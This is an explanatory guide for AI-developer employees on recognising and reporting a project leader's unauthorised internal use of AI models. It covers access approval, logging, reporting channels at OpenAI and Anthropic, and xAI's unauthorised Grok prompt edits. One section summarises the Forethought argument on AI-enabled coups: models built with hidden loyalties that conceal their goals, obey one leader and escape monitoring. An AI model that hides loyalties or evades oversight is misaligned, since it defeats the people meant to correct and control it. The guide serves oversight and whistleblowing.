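# Reporting a Project Leader's Unauthorised Use of AI Systems Inside an AI Developer

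## How AI developers authorise the use of their models

Companies that build advanced AI models also use them in their own work, and they set rules about which staff may run which models and for what purposes. Unauthorised use is any use outside those rules. Any employee might run a model for a purpose that nobody approved, copy its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), change the standing instructions it runs under, or use the company's computing resources for a private project. The problem is harder to handle when the employee is a project leader, who directs a team and its access to models and could be anyone from a research lead to an executive. Colleagues who notice a problem of this kind would normally take it to that leader. Their other options depend on how the company grants permission to use its models.

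### Models that staff can use and the public cannot

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that builds frontier models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of frontier AI developers.

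AI developers usually have better models internally than the ones they sell. Staff test and adjust a new model for weeks or months before release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, according to Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company intends it only for internal use, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

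*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that staff may use such models in personnel, legal or research departments. The stakes are highest in research, because models there write code, generate training data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. A company that believes such a figure has a strong reason to grant access quickly, as does a project leader with a deadline.

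Internal copies can also have fewer restrictions. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. For example, Anthropic's released models ship with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Staff may use a model before the developer has added these protections. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, because evaluators cannot tell how dangerous a model's answers would be if it refuses to give them. Kodama and Chen list minimally guardrailed versions among the things evaluators may need.

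In April 2025, Stix and colleagues suggested that safeguards were plausibly weaker when developers used their models internally, but they lacked public evidence for this. More evidence is now available. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) with weaker protections, which implies that employees could do so.

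### One authorisation, from request to expiry

Suppose a researcher wants to run a helpful-only version of an unreleased model for two weeks to measure how much it could help someone attack a computer network. She has to go through the approved channel, the procedure by which the company authorises a use of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published parts of such a procedure, mostly those that protect model weights, so reconstructing the whole sequence means combining both accounts and inferring some of the missing steps.

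The company has to approve a model for internal use before a project leader can make any request. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test whether Mythos Preview behaved as intended before opening it widely to staff.

The researcher must request access herself. At OpenAI she would do this through AccessManager, an internal service described in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). She searches for the resource she needs, and a language model suggests roles that would give her access, with the aim of steering her towards a specific role rather than a broad one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure for access to model weights in which the employee must log in with a physical security key and give a justification. The justification is more than a formality because it commits her to a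 purpose, and without it nobody can later show that she departed from one.

OpenAI's access policies determine who reviews and approves requests for each resource, and sensitive resources need more than one approver. Anthropic requires authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. As described, neither company's process requires the second person to come from outside the requester's team, which matters a good deal when the requester runs that team.

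The approvers have to decide whether this person should have this model and whether the purpose is acceptable. To judge the purpose, they would consult the company's acceptable-use policy for staff and its safety framework, the developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Charnock and colleagues list uses that a developer might prohibit outright, including letting a model release code into production on its own, giving it unsupervised access to customer data, and allowing it to modify its own weights. It makes sense for security and safety staff, as well as the researcher's own leader, to review a cyberattack test on a model that refuses no requests.

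Once they approve, the access system issues the grant. OpenAI's Identity Infrastructure Engineering team owns that system, according to the company's undated job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*. The advertised role's goal is to make routine access automatic and sensitive access "contextual, time-bound, and accountable", and to keep "break-glass" access (an emergency override) exceptional. An advertisement describes what a company wants to build, so it is weak evidence of what is already in use. In the example, a good grant would give only the researcher access to one model in one test environment.

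While she works, security staff are responsible for the logs. Anthropic gathers security events centrally, analyses them automatically and raises alerts on suspicious activity. OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated systems monitor its most capable models when they use tools, and page the safety, security and research teams about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

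The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they would probably miss a leader who used a model he was entitled to open to draft a plan for his own private venture. Logs can also be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use switched off both its weapons-related filters and the logging.

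The grant expires after two weeks. Both companies make sensitive access expire automatically, and a researcher who needs longer must renew it. She leaves a record made up of the request, its justification, the names of her approvers, the start and end dates, and a log. Use is unauthorised when what a person did does not match that record.

Legitimate exceptions to the rules complicate the trail. OpenAI considers it vital to allow exceptions in some cases, with compensating controls (other safeguards that make up for the one waived). In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to and bypasses of its controls among its unfinished work.

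### The three lines

The Three Lines Model is auditors' standard way of dividing responsibility for risk, and Schuett applies it to AI developers. The first line is the team that runs the work, and it has ultimate responsibility for managing the work's risks. The researcher and her project leader both belong to this team.

The second line supports the first with expertise, and also monitors and challenges it. Here it consists mainly of security and compliance staff, who receive reports, check that staff follow the rules and coordinate investigations. A security reviewer does second-line work by turning down the researcher's request, or by asking why she needs two weeks when two days would do.

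Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two lines do their jobs. For instance, it might take a sample of last quarter's access grants and check that someone reviewed them. It does not approve requests or run models itself. Unlike the other two lines, it is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. Executives should therefore find it much harder to pressure an internal auditor than a compliance officer who works for them.

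Schuett concedes that senior management can capture internal audit, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. He also thinks it could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Most listed companies have adopted the three lines model, but frontier AI developers may not have the internal audit function that Schuett argues they need, so an employee should check that her company has one before relying on it.

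### Escalation, whistleblowing and leaking

People use these words loosely, and an accused leader has an interest in using the worst of them. The right word usually depends on who receives the information and why the employee passes it on.

Internal escalation means taking a concern to someone inside the company with more authority or independence than the person who first heard it. The purpose is to get an answer or a decision, and the person raising the concern need not accuse anyone. For example, an engineer might ask her team lead about model runs that match no approved project, hear nothing for a week, and then put the same question to the head of security.

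Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation, in order to have it investigated or stopped. An engineer who tells the compliance function that a director has been using a model to search colleagues' private messages is a whistleblower, even though the report never leaves the company. Escalation and whistleblowing overlap. If she had first told her manager, then gone to compliance because he ignored her, she would have done both.

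Leaking means passing confidential information to someone who has no authority to receive it, for a purpose other than getting wrongdoing corrected. An engineer who sends an unreleased model's test scores to a friend at an investment fund has leaked them. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, lists leaking with fraud, sabotage and espionage among the harms insiders cause. The line between leaking and whistleblowing is least clear when an employee gives a journalist evidence of real wrongdoing, because she wants it corrected but the journalist has no authority to investigate or discipline anyone. An employee who reports only to people with that authority avoids this ambiguity.

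### Why a leader is hard to report

In this report, the reporting employee is the person who raises a concern, and the subject is the person whose conduct she reports. When the subject is a junior engineer, the authorisation system works roughly as designed because his leader can see the request, question him and withdraw his access. When the subject is the project leader, several of the safeguards fail at the same time.

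If company policy makes a project leader an approver for his team's models, his own request for access needs only a second signature. That signature may come from someone he manages and still formally satisfy two-party control. Stix and colleagues see the same problem at the top of a company, where a few leaders might have exclusive access to a model, with "limited accountability with little to no meaningful oversight". They add that an employee free to write a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every user's request) could tell it always to act in his own interest. A leader who sets the prompt for a shared model could give that instruction to the tool his whole team uses.

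The people best placed to notice an odd use of a model are those who share a codebase and computing budget with it, and they work for the project leader. He writes their reviews and influences their pay and their next project, so a witness who is sure of what she saw may still leave it to someone else to report.

The project leader may also control where the evidence is kept, including the justification, the project plan and the messages in which he explained what the runs were for. His staff may see a model running at two in the morning without knowing what he told the approvers. Security keeps its own logs, which is one reason to separate the second line from the first, but someone has to know which ones to ask for.

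Technical controls on access do little to stop an insider, whom RUSI describes as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2025, Anthropic's security standard was meant to prevent the theft of model weights, including by ordinary employees, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request it for a limited time. Many project leaders would fit that description. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the standard.

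Finally, the project leader may claim the authority to make exceptions, and he may be right. Some leaders have that authority, and some research does need a safeguard lifted for a week. A real exception should leave a record of who approved it, how long it lasts, and what protection replaced the one waived. But the team may never have seen that record, and without it a colleague cannot tell whether the leader obtained the exception properly or gave it to himself.

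## Deciding whether a leader's conduct should be reported

A colleague can report a leader without first establishing whether his exception is genuine. Her report needs to describe what she saw clearly enough for someone else to decide that and judge how soon they must act.

In an invented case, a project leader at an AI developer directs 12 people. The company has approved his team's use of up to 20 agents of an unreleased model, only to search its internal software for bugs and with all their activity logged. For nine days he has instead run 300 agents of that model to write training examples for the company's next model, using an account that skips the normal logging.

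Three engineers on the team know about the project leader's use of the AI systems. One noticed the computing charges, another found the account's name in a configuration file, and the third asked him about it. He told her that the chief executive had approved the work orally.

None of this proves bad intent. He may be trying to rescue a late project, and he may have an approval that nobody wrote down.

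### Five questions

The engineers can work through these in order:

1. What did the company approve?
2. What did the leader do?
3. Who had the authority to approve the difference?
4. Did anyone record that approval?
5. What harm could follow before anyone checks?

The order matters because nobody can say who should have approved the difference until they know what the difference is.

The engineers should read the project's written approval to find out what purpose, model, number of agents, end date and account the company approved. If they cannot see the approval, they should say so in the report and not guess what it contains.

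The engineers should be just as strict about what the leader did. The computing charges show when the agents ran and roughly how many there were, and the configuration file shows which account they used, but neither shows what the agents produced. The engineers know about the training examples only because the leader described the work when one of them asked.

In this case the leader departed from the approval on the task, the number of agents and the account, and different people may have authority over each. A head of research might be able to approve a new task, and whoever allocates computing power might approve the extra agents, but the security team is normally responsible for logging. Where the rules require a second approver, as OpenAI's do for sensitive resources, even the chief executive's approval might not be enough.

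The engineers may not have access to the record of a proper exception, so failing to find it is only weak evidence that no exception exists. But a leader who has an exception can usually produce the record in a few minutes.

The possible harm determines how quickly to act. If the agents' output is in a folder nobody uses, a delay of a few days would do little harm. If the company starts training its next model on that output on Monday, removing it later could be slow and expensive, and without logs nobody could reconstruct how the agents made it.

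An engineer should report if the leader went beyond what was approved and she has seen no good evidence that someone with the authority agreed to it. She does not have to be certain. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should come forward even when they are unsure whether what they saw amounts to misconduct.

### Checking the chief executive's approval

The engineer who heard the claim can check part of it herself. She can send the leader a short message asking where to find the exception, because she needs to know which rules apply to her own work. An honest leader can point to a record or ask the chief executive to confirm the approval in writing. If she fears that he would delete files or move the agents, she should skip the message and pass on his claim as she heard it. She should not search his messages or log in to the account, which could itself be a breach.

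Compliance or security staff can go further by asking the chief executive an open question, such as "What did you approve for this team, and when?" Asking "Did you approve the 300 agents?" would give away the answer. They should ask before the two men can compare versions of events, and find out whether the approval covered the task, the number of agents and the missing logs. They can also check when someone created the account. If it was already in use for this work before the conversation, the conversation cannot have been the reason for that use.

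If the claim turns out to be false, the leader has invented an approval, which is stronger evidence of a deliberate breach than the runs themselves.

The project leader's claim that he had permission may be partly true. Perhaps the chief executive told him in a corridor to do whatever it took to get the data ready, and he took that as permission for everything he did next. The company would then have to decide whether he could reasonably have understood the remark that way.

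Even if the claim is wholly true, it gives the engineers no reason to stay silent. The leader may have acted in good faith and would deserve much less of the blame, but the company would still have to ask whether its chief executive could waive logging alone and without a record. The report would then also concern the chief executive, so people who work for the chief executive should not decide it.

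### Disagreement, carelessness, intent and emergency

Colleagues should respond differently to a breach of the rules than to a decision they dislike, and some breaches cannot wait for a written report.

| Conduct | Example | What a colleague should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed decision | A leader with the authority to do so approves a risky test, records it and hears the objections | Argue against it in the usual meetings, and escalate if the people deciding lack important information |
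| Careless breach | A leader's two-week access grant should have ended, and he is still using the model on day 15 | Point it out, and report it if he carries on or if company policy makes every breach reportable |
| Deliberate breach | A leader knows that he needs approval and borrows a colleague's account to avoid asking | Report it without warning him |
| Emergency | Agents are copying model weights to an outside server | Call security at once and write the report afterwards |

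When a decision is disputed, OpenAI asks staff to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a meaningful debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is a sensible test for an open argument about whether a model is safe to release, but it is less useful when a leader controls the information, because his staff cannot see his intentions or reasons. The invented leader would fail it anyway, since there was no debate and three of his engineers found out what he was doing more or less by accident.

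Whether a breach was careless or deliberate depends on what the leader knew, which the engineers cannot see either. They can report facts that bear on it, such as whether he had a logged account available, whether he had requested approvals properly before, and whether he asked anyone to keep quiet. His use of the unlogged account looks bad, but an investigator can find out whether it was the only one with enough capacity for 300 agents.

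Whether something is an emergency depends on how urgently it needs a response, so even a careless mistake can be one. A leader who uses an unapproved model at three in the morning to stop an attack on the company's network may well be right to do so, provided he tells security as soon as he can. An emergency does not excuse waiting nine days to tell them.

On the facts so far, the invented case is a suspected deliberate breach. It becomes an emergency if the company is about to train a model on the output.

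### Two unauthorised changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed in 2025 that someone had twice changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation. Both changes affected a public product, and xAI did not disclose whether either person led a team, so they are only a partial match for the invented case. They do show how much the five questions can reveal when a company gives its own account of a breach.

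In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and chief engineer, confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation. According to eWeek, code reviewers missed the change.

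Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the change and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. In the posts that Nolan and eWeek reported, he promised no new controls. He argued that the system was working because users could read the prompt. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review.

In the next incident, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to the xAI statement that Gizmodo published. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and core values. It did not name the person responsible, and VentureBeat found its explanation "far from precise"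 about who had made the change and how.

Whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This time the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

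It is fairly clear that in both cases someone put an instruction into a live product without the approval that xAI required. Babuschkin's account of the February employee's motive might be a reason for a lighter penalty, but it does not make the change authorised. A colleague who noticed the change should have reported it, whatever she thought of the motive. The May change looks more like a deliberate breach because the person got around a review, although xAI did not explain why the person did so.

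It is much harder to tell who could have approved the changes, because xAI did not explain who had the authority to change Grok's prompt or whether an executive could order a change verbally. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that, since soon after Grok's launch, people had asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved in the February change, but outsiders have only the company's word for this. An xAI engineer could at least have asked to see the rule on who may approve changes.

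xAI did publish prompts. Its GitHub page lists a collection of them, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI developers, recorded the change while finding no such openness at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But in July 2025 Grok produced Nazi references, which xAI blamed on a code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison found that a line of the prompt that xAI held responsible did not appear anywhere in the published history. He thought that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. The same goes for records of exceptions: a record that depends on someone remembering to make it will have gaps.

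Users exposed both unauthorised changes because they could see Grok's answers and, in February, its prompt. Nobody outside the company can see the invented leader's 300 agents. If his engineers keep quiet, others may not notice for a long time.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Some researchers think a leader's private use of powerful models could eventually threaten far more than his company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the head of an AI project could one day use its models to seize control of a country. The report does not claim that any AI company leader has tried this, and its illustrative story is fictional.

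Powerful people need other people to carry out their plans. Soldiers can refuse an order, and engineers can warn others about a project or refuse to build it. A leader who replaced his staff with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer face that check. Forethought imagines a company that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. Those systems would carry out instructions that were harmful but legal.

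A leader could also gain exclusive access to the strongest models. Companies are likely to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption from the restrictions and the monitoring, perhaps by arguing that it would make him more productive. He would also have a lot of influence over who gets computing power.

Finally, he could have his AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next model, so that the model would appear to serve everyone while secretly favouring him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them might eventually control military equipment.

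In Forethought's fictional scenario, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build hidden loyalties into the military's systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story illustrates how the parts of the argument could fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of it depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time.

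The hypothetical leader has two of these advantages on a small scale, since nobody monitors his agents and their output may shape the next model. That is a good reason to take the unlogged account seriously, but not to suspect him of plotting a coup. An engineer who used the word "coup" in her report would make it easier to dismiss.

Forethought advises developers to log how staff use internal models and compare the logs with each person's official duties. This would probably catch the leader in its invented scenario, whose team's approved work was finding bugs. Staff could be allowed to do sensitive research by default and have it reviewed afterwards, or the models could refuse to help until several people had approved the work. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more approvals. If companies train models without safeguards at all, they could limit access to interfaces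 that record their use.

Other recommendations are aimed at executives. Security should hold against the most senior people in the company, and different teams should be in charge of different stages of development. Several people should review the code that goes into a model. Staff should store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that they can tell if someone has altered them. Auditors, ideally from outside the company, should look for hidden loyalties and have access to the training data. Protected reporting channels for whistleblowers are a backup in case these measures fail.

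Forethought argues that the safeguards are still useful even though a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove many of them first. It says that other powerful people would resist losing some of them, such as shared control over decisions, and that many leaders would only consider seizing power if an easy opportunity came up.

Davidson discussed other objections in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He raised one himself, that hidden loyalties may be hard to keep secret. The company would have to conceal its training records, and someone might discover the loyalty years later by running a new test on the stored model. He thought it would be very hard to get away with this in 2025 but was unsure how long that would remain true.

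Filan suggested that fear might deter a leader from training a model to be secretly loyal to him, since a model that can hide its loyalty might also be hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have better tests than anyone else and good reason to trust the results. He conceded that companies worried about hidden goals would be more hesitant.

Filan also pointed out that employees move between companies and talk. Davidson agreed that asking staff to keep a coup quiet would backfire on a company. This objection is strong as long as AI developers need large human staffs, which is why the argument depends so heavily on leaders being able to replace those employees.

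Filan also objected to the remedy. He argued that AI systems that always enforced the law might prevent good changes as well as bad ones, and gave the example of the United States, which began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson thought Filan might be right and had no settled answer.

When asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He suggested that it might come from two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher. This figure is too uncertain to base a decision on. The case for logging and second signatures doesn't depend on it, because a company has good reason to want both even if it is only worried about theft or fraud.

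### Why the label matters at OpenAI

OpenAI distinguishes misconduct from what it calls "AI Safety Concerns". When an employee reports a leader, the company may open a formal investigation or respond more mildly, depending on how it classifies her report.

Misconduct includes intentional violations of the company's policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. When a report contains a credible allegation of misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether someone broke the rules. If someone did, the company can discipline them.

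An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The compliance team reviews it with experts to see whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may take the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board, or it may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that already involves the appropriate people. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation".

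A decent reason for having a separate review is that researchers at an AI company often disagree about safety and would probably speak less freely if every disagreement could set off an investigation of a colleague.

But the two categories overlap. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI Safety Concern. A leader who knowingly ignored the framework would presumably also have intentionally violated AI policy, which is misconduct. If an engineer writes only that the team did not comply with the framework, the company may review the decision when she wanted it to investigate the leader. In the invented case, the reviewers might learn that the chief executive had approved the runs, conclude that the appropriate people were involved, and stop there.

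She cannot prove intent, but she can include the facts that suggest it. She may not need to show intent at all, because OpenAI lists violations of security policy, including improper system access and bypassing access controls, as misconduct without requiring that they be intentional. It is unclear whether skipping the logs counts as bypassing an access control, but it would be misconduct if a security policy required logging. The account may therefore be her best route to a formal investigation, even though the 300 agents are more striking.

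If the three engineers worked at OpenAI, one of them could write:

> For nine days, about 300 agents of [model] have run under [leader]'s direction. He told me on [date] that they are writing training examples for the next model. Our project's approval covers up to 20 agents looking for software bugs. The 300 agents use [account], which does not send their activity to the normal logs. He also said that the chief executive had approved this orally. I have not seen a written exception and do not know whether one exists. I am reporting possible misconduct: use of the model outside our approval, and possible violations of security policy through the unlogged account. This may have been intentional, because he knew the terms of the approval and had a logged account available. I am also raising an AI Safety Concern, because the company may train its next model on this output before anyone has reviewed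 it, and without logs we may be unable to find out what the agents did. Please investigate the possible misconduct and review the safety concern separately, and tell me how you have classified each part.

She should include the sentence about the logged account only if she knows it is true. Without the final request, she may not learn that the company has treated the whole report as a safety concern. If it has, she can reply that her questions about the account and the claimed approval are about a person's conduct, and ask again for an investigation.

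## Recording evidence and choosing an internal channel

The engineer can write that report only if she still has the dates, the account name and the leader's own words. She should start taking notes on the day she first suspects something, before she has decided whom to tell. She should also gather evidence without breaking the access rules herself, or the company will have to investigate her as well as her leader.

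### What to write down

Each note should give the date and time, what she saw or heard, who else was there, and the names of the model, account and systems involved. If the leader told her to do something, such as use the account or keep quiet about it, she should write down his exact words. She should also note which approval she compared his conduct with and where the original records are. She rarely needs to copy the logs, because an investigator with the right access can retrieve them in minutes once he knows where they are.

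The engineer who questioned the leader might write:

> At about 4:20 p.m. on Tuesday 9 June, I asked [leader] in his office why our project was running about 300 agents. He said they were writing training examples for the next model and that [chief executive] had approved it orally. He did not mention a written exception. Nobody else was in the room. I wrote this at 4:45 p.m. I have seen but not copied our project's approval (up to 20 agents, bug search only, all activity logged), the computing charges since 1 June, and the configuration file that names [account]. I do not know what the agents have produced or whether anyone recorded an exception.

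The last line is worth including because it shows an investigator the limits of what she knows. If she later finds a mistake, she should add a dated correction and leave the original unchanged, since rewriting the note looks as if she has changed her story.

The project leader could read notes kept on a shared team drive, and an employee who is suspended after reporting the leader will lose access to everything on the company's systems. But a note at home that names an unreleased model may breach confidentiality. It is usually best for the employee to keep the detailed note in a company file that the leader cannot open, and to send it to compliance early so that someone else has a copy. At home she can keep a brief diary of the day she reported, the case number, who interviewed her, and any later change in her duties or pay, but it should contain nothing about the model.

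### What not to collect

She should look only at what she would have opened anyway for her work, such as her own project's approval, charges and configuration files. She should not open the leader's messages or a restricted folder where the agents may be saving their output.

A well-meaning employee could easily break OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy while recording evidence. The policy classes "exfiltration of internal information" as security misconduct, and taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". An engineer who photographs her screen with her own phone has probably taken documents outside that system. The legal exception may help her, but she should ask a lawyer how far it goes before she relies on it.

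The same policy prohibits setting up unauthorised communication channels. Three worried engineers at OpenAI who start a private group chat on their phones could be disciplined for the chat itself, so they would do better to talk in person. They should also keep any work messages about the runs, including embarrassing ones, because OpenAI treats failing to keep records under a legal hold (an order to preserve them) as misconduct.

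Searching for proof may also trigger security alerts. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to plant decoys, including fake model weights, to catch people entering systems without authorisation. An engineer who searched for the leader's files at a company with such decoys could be mistaken for a thief.

She should never copy code or model weights as evidence. Investigators can examine both where they are, and a second copy of the weights would create the risk that the security rules exist to prevent. If she fears the leader will delete something, she should call security and tell them which file or log to save. If she has already copied something she shouldn't have, she should get legal advice before passing it on or deleting it, because deletion could look like destroying evidence.

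### Trade secrets and lawyers

An employee may have to reveal a trade secret to describe the problem to a lawyer. Under US law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016), she is not liable under federal or state trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a lawyer, or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit.

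Those conditions exclude many disclosures. The invented leader may have broken company policy but not the law. A journalist, a friend at another developer or an outside safety researcher is neither a lawyer nor an official. Someone who unlawfully accessed a system to get a secret can still be liable for that access, even if she gave the secret only to her lawyer. The immunity is from trade secret claims and may not protect against other claims the company might bring.

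OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

A lawyer can usually give useful advice without hearing any secrets. The engineer can say that her manager is running about 15 times as many copies of a program as the company approved, through an account that skips the logs, and that he claims the chief executive agreed. She does not have to explain what the model can do or how the company trained it. If the lawyer needs more, they can work out together how she may provide it.

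The engineer needs her own lawyer, because a company lawyer, however sympathetic and honest, represents the company. OpenAI lists its legal department among the places where staff can report misconduct, but if the company's interests conflict with the engineer's, as they might if the chief executive did approve the runs, the department's lawyers have to serve the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI developers, quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers also have no obligation to pass complaints to the government.

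Legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' conversations with their clients confidential, can make this worse. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out the company claiming privilege over discussions of a report. An engineer could tell the legal department everything and later be unable to get the notes of that meeting for her own case. At the start of any interview with a company lawyer, she should ask whom the lawyer represents and write down the answer.

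AIWI recommends consulting independent counsel before escalating any high-stakes concern, and it can refer people to lawyers who work for free. An employee doesn't need a lawyer to report something minor, such as a colleague's access grant running two days over. She should see one before reporting if an executive may be involved, if she is considering going outside the company, or if she may have broken a rule herself. She should also see one before signing a new agreement or handing over a personal device.

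In the invented case, the leader has involved the chief executive, so the engineer should call a lawyer that day. If training starts on Monday and the lawyer can't see her until Wednesday, she should report before the meeting.

### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, staff can report suspected misconduct to their manager, compliance, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the company's Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Anyone who receives a report they cannot resolve must pass it on. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, because the discussion often needs a lot of context, but they can go to compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

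The invented leader's team cannot use the first of these channels, because he is their manager. Compliance is the best choice for most of what they know, since it tracks each concern and brings in the relevant experts. Security can examine the unlogged account and is the right first contact if unauthorised use is happening now. The engineers can send the same report to both departments and say so in it, so that neither assumes the other is handling the matter.

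The policy is weakest for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report, but AIWI found no separate process for reports about senior leaders and could not tell how independent compliance staff are from executives. An engineer whose report mentions the chief executive should therefore ask in the report that nobody who works for him decide what happens to it.

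Anthropic has a narrower public policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When the company first published this narrower policy in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, who was in charge of carrying out the RSP. Reports about the Officer went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting platform.

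Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. Anthropic says the revision expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible breaches. Anyone with a concern about the Officer should check the current version for the alternative senior recipient, since advice based on the December version may be out of date.

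Under the revised policy, an informal talk does not start an investigation. This makes it easier for an engineer to ask, without accusing anyone, whether an unlogged account would breach the RSP. But she could easily believe she had reported the leader when the company had only answered a question. If she wants an investigation, she should follow the talk with a written message that says "I am making a report".

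Her concern could also fall outside the policy's scope. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under separate policies that it had not made public by December 2025. The RSP may not cover cyberattack risks either. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes RSP thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but puts cyber offence under a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP has also changed since Anthropic aligned the reporting policy with version 3.0, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July.

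An engineer at Anthropic should not have to work out which policy the hypothetical leader broke. She can describe the conduct and add, "If this falls outside the RSP policy, please send it to whoever handles other misconduct and tell me who that is."

| What she needs | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To stop something now | Security | The emergency alerting and response system, which covers potentially harmful uses |
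| An investigation of a leader's conduct | Compliance, human resources, legal or security investigators | A formal report to the Responsible Scaling Officer if the RSP is involved; otherwise the company's internal misconduct policies |
| A discussion of a safety problem | Ordinary meetings, then compliance | The general forum for sharing concerns |
| To ask whether something is a breach | A manager or compliance | An informal inquiry, which starts no investigation |
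| Anonymity | The Integrity Line | The anonymous channel for RSP violations |
| To report the usual recipient | Another listed channel, with a request for a conflict check | The alternative recipient in the current policy; in December 2025, the president |

Staff at other developers have less guidance. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. xAI said it had an unpublished policy that explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. An xAI engineer who saw 300 unapproved agents running might therefore have to argue that the runs were illegal before the policy applied. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity and set no deadlines for a reply.

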